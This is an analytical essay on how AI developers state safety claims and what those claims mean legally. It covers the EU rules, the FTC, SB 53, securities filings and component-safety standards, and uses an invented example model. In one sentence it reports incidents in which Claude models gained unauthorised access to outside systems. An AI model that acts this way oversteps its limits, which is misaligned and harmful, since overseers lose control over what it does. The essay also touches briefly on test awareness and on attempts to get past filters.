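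Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Many use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under that chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a model report before release. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

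This second requirement is unusually useful because it makes a developer identify the assumptions behind its claim. Under the Code, tests should also reflect the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a builder may never see the conditions that affect its product.

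The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Builders of high-risk systems should check which date now applies to their product.

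### When a builder repeats a true claim

Suppose a developer truthfully reports that, in its app with all safeguards on, the assistant responded appropriately in 99% of test conversations about self-harm. Another company builds a study helper for teenagers on the same model, without the app's filters or instructions, and advertises that its tutor "responds appropriately in 99% of conversations about self-harm". If a proper test of the tutor would have given 70%, then 30 out of 100 such conversations would go wrong instead of one.

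The builder has a serious problem under the FTC's test because its claim is about the tutor, its only evidence is about another product, and parents would care about the difference. Sincerely believing the figure is not a defence. A more careful advertisement might say that the tutor "runs on a model that scored 99% in its developer's app". This would be true, but many parents would still think the figure described the tutor, so omitting that it describes another product could mislead them.

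The developer faces much less legal risk, because it named its app and stated that the safeguards were on. Its position would be weaker if it had given the builder marketing text that left out those conditions. The FTC has long held that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive customers. This theory has limits, and in December 2025 the agency set aside an order against the AI writing service Rytr that relied partly on it.

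SB 53 would not help the parents, because the builder is not a frontier developer and ordinary self-harm conversations do not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. If the statements were about biological weapons instead, the law would cover the developer's original statement, but that statement would still be accurate. The law would not cover the builder's inaccurate version, because the builder would still not be a frontier developer.

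In the EU, regulators could first ask whether the developer's documentation would have warned the builder. If it described the model's limits when used without the filters, the builder ignored information it had. If it contained only the 99% figure, the developer may have failed to explain an important limitation. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices could separately apply to the builder's advertisement.

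The revised EU directive on product liability may also matter if a teenager is injured. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can consider how a company presented its product when deciding whether it was defective, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. A court would have to decide whether a model that performs well with filters is defective without them, or whether the fault lies entirely in the product built without them.

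The duty to inform could therefore prevent the false advertisement, whereas the FTC would probably learn of it only after publication. But documentation helps only if the builder reads it, and the Act doesn't require the builder to repeat the developer's conditions in its own advertising.

### What a securities filing adds

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement that describes the main risks to the investment. Buyers of the shares can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omission, usually without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The company therefore has a strong reason to list what could go wrong, which it lacks when it announces a new model and wants to reassure customers.

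The August risk report and Anthropic's amended November filing can be compared directly on one point, the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Read on its own, the report gave a more reassuring picture than the filing. Anthropic's decision to rely on expected progress in the filing also mattered legally, because the statutory protection that companies usually have for forward-looking statements does not apply to an initial public offering.

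The filing and the release documents also define importance differently. A risk factor has to matter to the company's business. If a model gives a few hundred patients bad advice through another company's chatbot, the effect on Anthropic's revenue might be too small to mention, even though the failure would matter a great deal to the hospital. A system card is more likely to contain the test result and configuration that the hospital needs, and a long list of risk factors is no substitute for that evidence.

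Two rules for securities disclosures would also improve system cards. US appeals courts have found that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. After the July incidents, a warning that Claude models "could" gain unauthorised access to outside systems would be misleading unless the developer added that they already had. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can also mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A "low" risk rating is such an opinion, and readers need to know how the company reached it.

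### Precision or defensive vagueness

Liability can make developers more careful without making them more informative. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, and US courts often dismiss such statements as too vague for anyone to rely on. Customers can check a claim that a filter blocks 99% of a named set of attacks, but prosecutors can test it too, so a company that worries only about lawsuits may prefer the vague statement.

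One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, especially if their views differ from prevailing opinion. The good-faith exception weakens this objection because it protects reasonable estimates that prove wrong. The duty to publish also weakens it, because large developers cannot respond to the ban by saying nothing. They can still say less in interviews, blog posts and the parts of a system card that no law requires.

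SB 53 also allows companies to write much of the standard they have to meet. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. A detailed plan gives critics more ways to show a violation. OpenAI could defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by pointing to ambiguity in its own framework, although Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the relevant text did not look ambiguous to him. If regulators accept such defences easily, companies will have little reason to clarify their frameworks before a release.

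The requirement for prior evidence, by contrast, gives developers a reason to be precise, as long as they want to make a claim that customers can use. A developer that wants to advertise "safe for healthcare" needs evidence about a huge range of products. It needs much less evidence to state how often its own app passed a particular test with its filters on. This narrower statement is easier to defend and still informs customers.

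SB 53 allows a developer to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Attorney General could therefore compare a vague public summary with what the company had written privately.

There is little evidence yet about which effect is stronger. Anthropic moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall judgements of risk in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. That change made violations harder to identify, but the timing does not show that the law caused it. OpenAI later cautioned, accurately, that clean tests do not prove GPT-6 Astra reliable in every setting, but a company could say the same of any model.

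The duties to publish may not last in their present form. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a challenge by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, to a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates its First Amendment right to free speech, and legal experts worry that an appeals court ruling could weaken other transparency laws too. If the duties to publish were struck down, bans on misleading advertising would probably survive, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Developers would still be liable for what they chose to publish, so publishing nothing would carry the least legal risk.

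## How to write a safety claim that states its conditions

A developer can avoid false or vague promises by stating the conditions under which a claim holds. Other industries do this for parts that may end up in many products. UL (2014), a US company that certifies products for safety, uses one mark for complete products and another for components such as relays and motors. The component mark comes with "conditions of acceptability". For a contactor, a kind of electrical switch, these might require factory wiring and a check of the spacing between live metal parts and the enclosure in the finished product. Any other use of the part triggers a new evaluation. UL tells inspectors to treat equipment that carries only a component mark as uncertified.

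### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part whose supplier doesn't know which car it will go into. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's trade association, explains how this works for software. The supplier assumes what the car will require of the software and what the rest of the car will provide, designs and tests the software on that basis, and lists its assumptions in a safety manual.

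The integrator, the company that puts the part into a car, has to confirm that the supplier's assumed requirements match its own and that every "assumption of use" holds. If either check fails, the integrator must add protection or find another part. The integrator also has to meet any safety requirements that the part doesn't cover.

ZVEI's guideline analyzes software that locks a parked car's steering column. The software gets the car's speed from a separate control unit. If that signal wrongly reads zero, the software could lock the steering while the car is moving. The software can reject a corrupted message, but it can't check whether the other unit measured the speed correctly. A company selling this software on its own would therefore have to list a reliable speed signal as an assumption of use.

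An integrator that can't meet an assumption may still be able to use the part. In a safety manual for some of its chips, Microchip allows integrators to show that another measure works about as well, or that the issue is irrelevant to their product. Failing that, they must estimate how much the failure rate rises. If they do none of these, Microchip's failure analysis is no longer valid for their product. A hospital that replaces a developer's safety instructions could likewise measure how much worse the model behaves.

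Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, express this arrangement as a set of contracts. A strong contract has assumptions *A* that every user of the part must meet and a guarantee *G* that then always holds. A weak contract adds assumptions *B* that only some users will meet, in return for a further guarantee *H*:

*A* → *G*

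*A* and *B* → *H*

A capability claim is close to a strong contract, because it should hold whatever instructions the model receives. Anthropic's self-harm results for Fable 5.1 are more like two weak contracts, one for use with the claude.ai instructions and one for use without instructions, and neither covers a builder that writes its own instructions. Šljivo and colleagues recommend that a contract's assumptions record the conditions under which it was tested, which would make this gap obvious.

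The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), still-active guidance from the US aviation regulator, also requires the supplier to state, for each safety objective, whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes and what the integrator still has to do. The supplier can't claim full credit if the integrator has anything left to do, even if the supplier gives complete instructions. The FAA emphasises that accepting a component in one project does not approve it for another.

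### Where the analogy fails

These methods work best when a part has a specification, and general-purpose models don't have a complete one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. This makes it hard even to define a fault. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, not by a system's normal performance (ISO, 2018). A language model that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine may be performing normally.

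Unused functions are also harder to deal with in AI models than in conventional software. A carmaker that needs only half of a software component can check that nothing in the car calls the other half. A hospital can't check that nobody will use its model's ability to write malware, because any patient who types a message might ask for it.

ZVEI's guideline does not assign software a probability of failure, since a given fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't. But a language model may refuse the same request nine times and comply the tenth, so its developer can promise only a refusal rate.

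Assumptions about a model can also be hard to check and to keep true. An inspector can look at a contactor's wiring, but a builder can't easily confirm that all its users are adults. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but the company hosting a model may update it without telling the builder. It still makes sense for an AI developer to state its assumptions and for the builder to confirm them, but the builder has to keep checking after launch.

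### Ways to record the conditions

In a structured safety case, an argument connects each claim to its evidence. If a developer claims that a model cannot design a toxin because testers failed to make it do so, the developer has to explain why the testers would probably have succeeded if the model had the ability. Stein-Perlman often found this step missing.

*A Structured Approach*, based on a review of 112 studies, sorts claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, which can overlap. It provides templates for combining them with different kinds of argument and evidence. It recommends conditional claims that specify the context, the limits of each party's control and any assumptions about capability. It also recommends naming the changes that should trigger an update. A builder could then see that a new filter affects the claim about blocked requests but not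 the claim about the toxin.

A safety case can be long, so a reader also needs a list of what it claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a "claim inventory" for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. For each claim, the researchers would state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which surrounding components were present and what remained uncertain. They would also choose one of three levels of disclosure, and the level they chose would limit how much the claim can support.

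| Tier | What the researchers disclose | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Enough for anyone to rerun the test, including prompts, code and scoring rules | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| **Controlled** | Sensitive material to confidential reviewers, and a summary to the public | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
| **Restricted** | The claim, and the reasons why even confidential reviewers can't see the evidence | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

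In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 2,400 prompts about weapons and claims that the model falls below a danger threshold. Confidential reviewers accept the claim within its stated scope, with three caveats. The grading model's grades differed from human grades about 8% of the time, nobody tested the developer's model as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test. A company building an agent would see from these caveats that the claim doesn't cover its product. The example also shows that filling in a form doesn't guarantee a careful claim, since another entry says that training "reduces" the refusal rate when the rate rises from 71% to 94%.

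The inventory would take little effort, and developers could adopt it for system cards without waiting for a conference. Confidential review is harder to expand. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with no more than five papers per conference cycle, each taking 40 to 60 hours of reviewers' time.

Neither method ensures that the conditions stay with a model when other people download and alter it. The Safety Card template from Chae and colleagues addresses this for open-weight models. It states that the safety properties apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint" (a checkpoint is one saved version of the weights). Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update the card or replace it, using new evaluations. The developer also lists known failures, anything it has not tested, and its assumptions about deployment, for instance that nobody will monitor use.

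The template is less demanding about evidence. Its medical section has boxes for whether the model avoids unqualified diagnoses and refers users to professionals, but the developer doesn't have to give a failure rate. A developer could tick every box for a model that misses one emergency in 50. After fine-tuning, the recommended minimum is a spot check of key scenarios. That would probably catch a collapse like the one Guo and colleagues found, but it could easily miss a rise in failures from 1% to 3%. A card that kept the same rule about versions but required measured failure rates would be more useful to a hospital.

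### Rewriting "our model is safe for medical use"

Suppose a developer advertises its model, M 4.1, as "safe for medical use". Medical use could mean answering patients, summarising records or helping researchers, and each can go wrong in several ways. The table replaces the slogan with three claims that a hospital could check. The model and all the figures are invented, and the upper limits are at 95% confidence.

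| | Capability claim | Behaviour claim | Safeguard claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | M 4.1 can name the patient from no more than 0.2% of anonymised notes | When an adult describes emergency symptoms, M 4.1 fails to recommend emergency care no more than 1.5% of the time | Filter F2 stops at least 96% of sustained attempts to learn a lethal dose of a common medicine |
| **Tested configurations** | A copy trained not to refuse, without filters or web search | The released model with the developer's instructions, in English conversations of up to ten messages, without filters or patient records | The released model with F2 on the developer's API, using text only |
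| **Conditions of use** | Remove names, dates and addresses; connect no web search or other data about people | Keep the developer's instructions; admit only adults; start a new conversation after ten messages | Send all traffic through F2; never pass a blocked request to another model |
| **Evidence** | No patients named from 2,000 notes, so an upper limit of 0.15% | 30 failures in 3,000 separately written cases, or 1.0%, with an upper limit of 1.4% | 8 of 400 attackers succeeded within 50 attempts each, or 2%, with an upper limit of 3.6% |
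| **Remaining risk** | A very rare disease may still identify someone | About one emergency in 100 gets the wrong advice; other languages are untested | Attackers may make more attempts or use images; F2 also blocks 3% of harmless dosing questions |
| **Events that end the claim** | Fine-tuning, a new data source or a better method of identifying people | New weights, changed instructions, longer conversations or added records | New weights, a new version of F2, a reliable new attack or a move to a host without F2 |

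The testers could check their method for the capability claim by repeating the test with web search on. If the model then named 84 of the 2,000 patients, or 4.2%, that would show that the method works and why the claim excludes web search. The claim no longer applies after fine-tuning, because training data from a hospital could teach the model the patients' names.

Writing out the configurations also shows that the developer measured emergency advice with F2 off, while a hospital that wants the protection against lethal-dose requests will have it on. F2 might block a message from someone who has just taken an overdose and needs the model to recommend emergency care. The developer therefore has to rerun the 3,000 cases with F2 on before a hospital can rely on both claims together.

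Even then, the developer has not shown that the hospital's chatbot is safe. If 4,000 patients a year describe emergencies to it, a 1.0% failure rate means about 40 get the wrong advice, and the upper limit of 1.4% would mean 56. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether a nurse reads the conversations and what those patients would have done without the chatbot, so only the hospital can claim that it is.

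England's health service already divides the work in this way for health software. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer's safety report lists the risks, the controls built into the product and any controls transferred to the organisation using it. That organisation then assesses the risks in its own setting. For M 4.1, the transferred controls would be the conditions of use. The details may change because the NHS is reviewing both standards. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

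Suppose the hospital wants to use its own instructions instead of the developer's. Following Microchip's approach, it could run 300 of the emergency cases with the new instructions. If the model fails nine, the estimated failure rate is 3%, with an upper limit of about 5%. The hospital would then expect about 120 failures a year instead of 40, and could decide whether its instructions are worth the extra failures.

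The developer can still advertise the result briefly: "In short English conversations with adults, M 4.1 missed 1% of emergencies when using our instructions. We have not tested it with patient records." This is less impressive than "safe for medical use", but it gives a hospital a figure to compare and a clear warning if it plans to use the model with patient records.

### Objections to conditional claims

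A developer could use conditions to shift blame. For example, nobody can meet the condition "Builders must ensure that all answers are accurate", and it would make every failure the builder's fault. Even reasonable conditions can be too difficult for a small organisation to meet. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* acknowledges that a single general practice may not have the expertise for this assurance work and suggests seeking help from a local network or the body that commissions its services.

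The FAA addresses this objection by requiring the supplier to give integrators both instructions and the data they need to finish the work, including test procedures they have to repeat. M 4.1's developer could likewise give hospitals the emergency cases and scoring rules, and have its API warn them when a conversation passes ten messages. A condition is fair if the builder can check it and has the resources to meet it. If the developer could meet it with fewer resources, or knows that most builders ignore it, stating the condition is a poor substitute for fixing the problem. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject some conditions, but not to leave conditions unstated.

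Another worry is that a claim narrow enough to be true may be useless. Few hospitals will use M 4.1 exactly as the developer tested it, and a competitor's vague promise may sell better. But a narrow claim can save a builder work. The hospital, for example, needed only 300 cases to estimate the effect of its own instructions. Developers can also make broader claims when they have an argument for them, as Anthropic does when it applies capability results from Mythos to Fable. Competition from vague promises is a harder problem. Chae and colleagues suggest that model-hosting sites could display well-documented models more prominently, but nobody has shown that this would outweigh the appeal of a simple promise.

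Details can also help attackers. If the developer says it tested F2 only on text, an attacker may try images. Confidential review works well for successful attack prompts, which builders seldom need. It works less well for the gap in testing, since a hospital that accepts photographs has to know that F2 may not protect it. The developer could tell only its customers, but some customers are attackers. For a gap this easy to discover, it is probably better to warn everyone and turn off images until F2 covers them.

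Many people won't read the conditions. Chae and colleagues cite the poor record of nutrition labels and privacy notices, but reply that model documentation is for technically capable readers. The managers who buy software for a hospital are less likely to fit that description than engineers are. A short summary would help, like the data sheet the FAA requires for aircraft software, which covers a component's functions, limitations, assumptions and known problems. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to publish more of this information in a form that software can read. A hospital's system could then block anonymised notes from being sent to M 4.1 while web search was on, even if nobody at the hospital had read the card.

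The most practical objection is that nobody can test every configuration. A product with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 (2^10) possible setups. Running 3,000 cases on each would take more than three million tests, and varying the instructions would add more.

Developers can instead test a few reference configurations, which are complete setups with fixed weights, instructions, tools and filters. One might be a chatbot for patients without access to records, and another an assistant that summarises records for doctors. A builder could copy one, or modify it and test the changes. Similarly, the FAA accepts a reusable component only after approving a real product that contains it. Reference configurations are only a partial answer for AI, because a product that looks close to the reference may still behave differently. Gringras found that two agent scaffolds with the same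 basic design had very different effects on a model's accuracy.

Builders also have to decide how much to retest after a change. Šljivo and colleagues recommend reassessing all of a component's contracts whenever someone modifies the component or the system around it. For M 4.1, new weights would justify rerunning every test. After a small edit to the instructions, a hospital might start with 300 emergency cases and investigate if seven or more failed. If the true failure rate were still 1%, there would be a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the rate had tripled, the hospital would detect the change about 80% of the time. It could easily miss a smaller increase, so it would still have to monitor real conversations.

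Retesting also depends on builders and developers telling each other about changes and failures. The FAA requires suppliers to keep a list of every company that uses their component, and requires integrators to report problems to those suppliers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each fixed safety flaw in an AI system its own identifier, so a builder can check whether its version includes the fix. An API provider could do both, because it knows its customers and can warn them before it changes a model, but the developer of an open-weight model has no list of users to warn.
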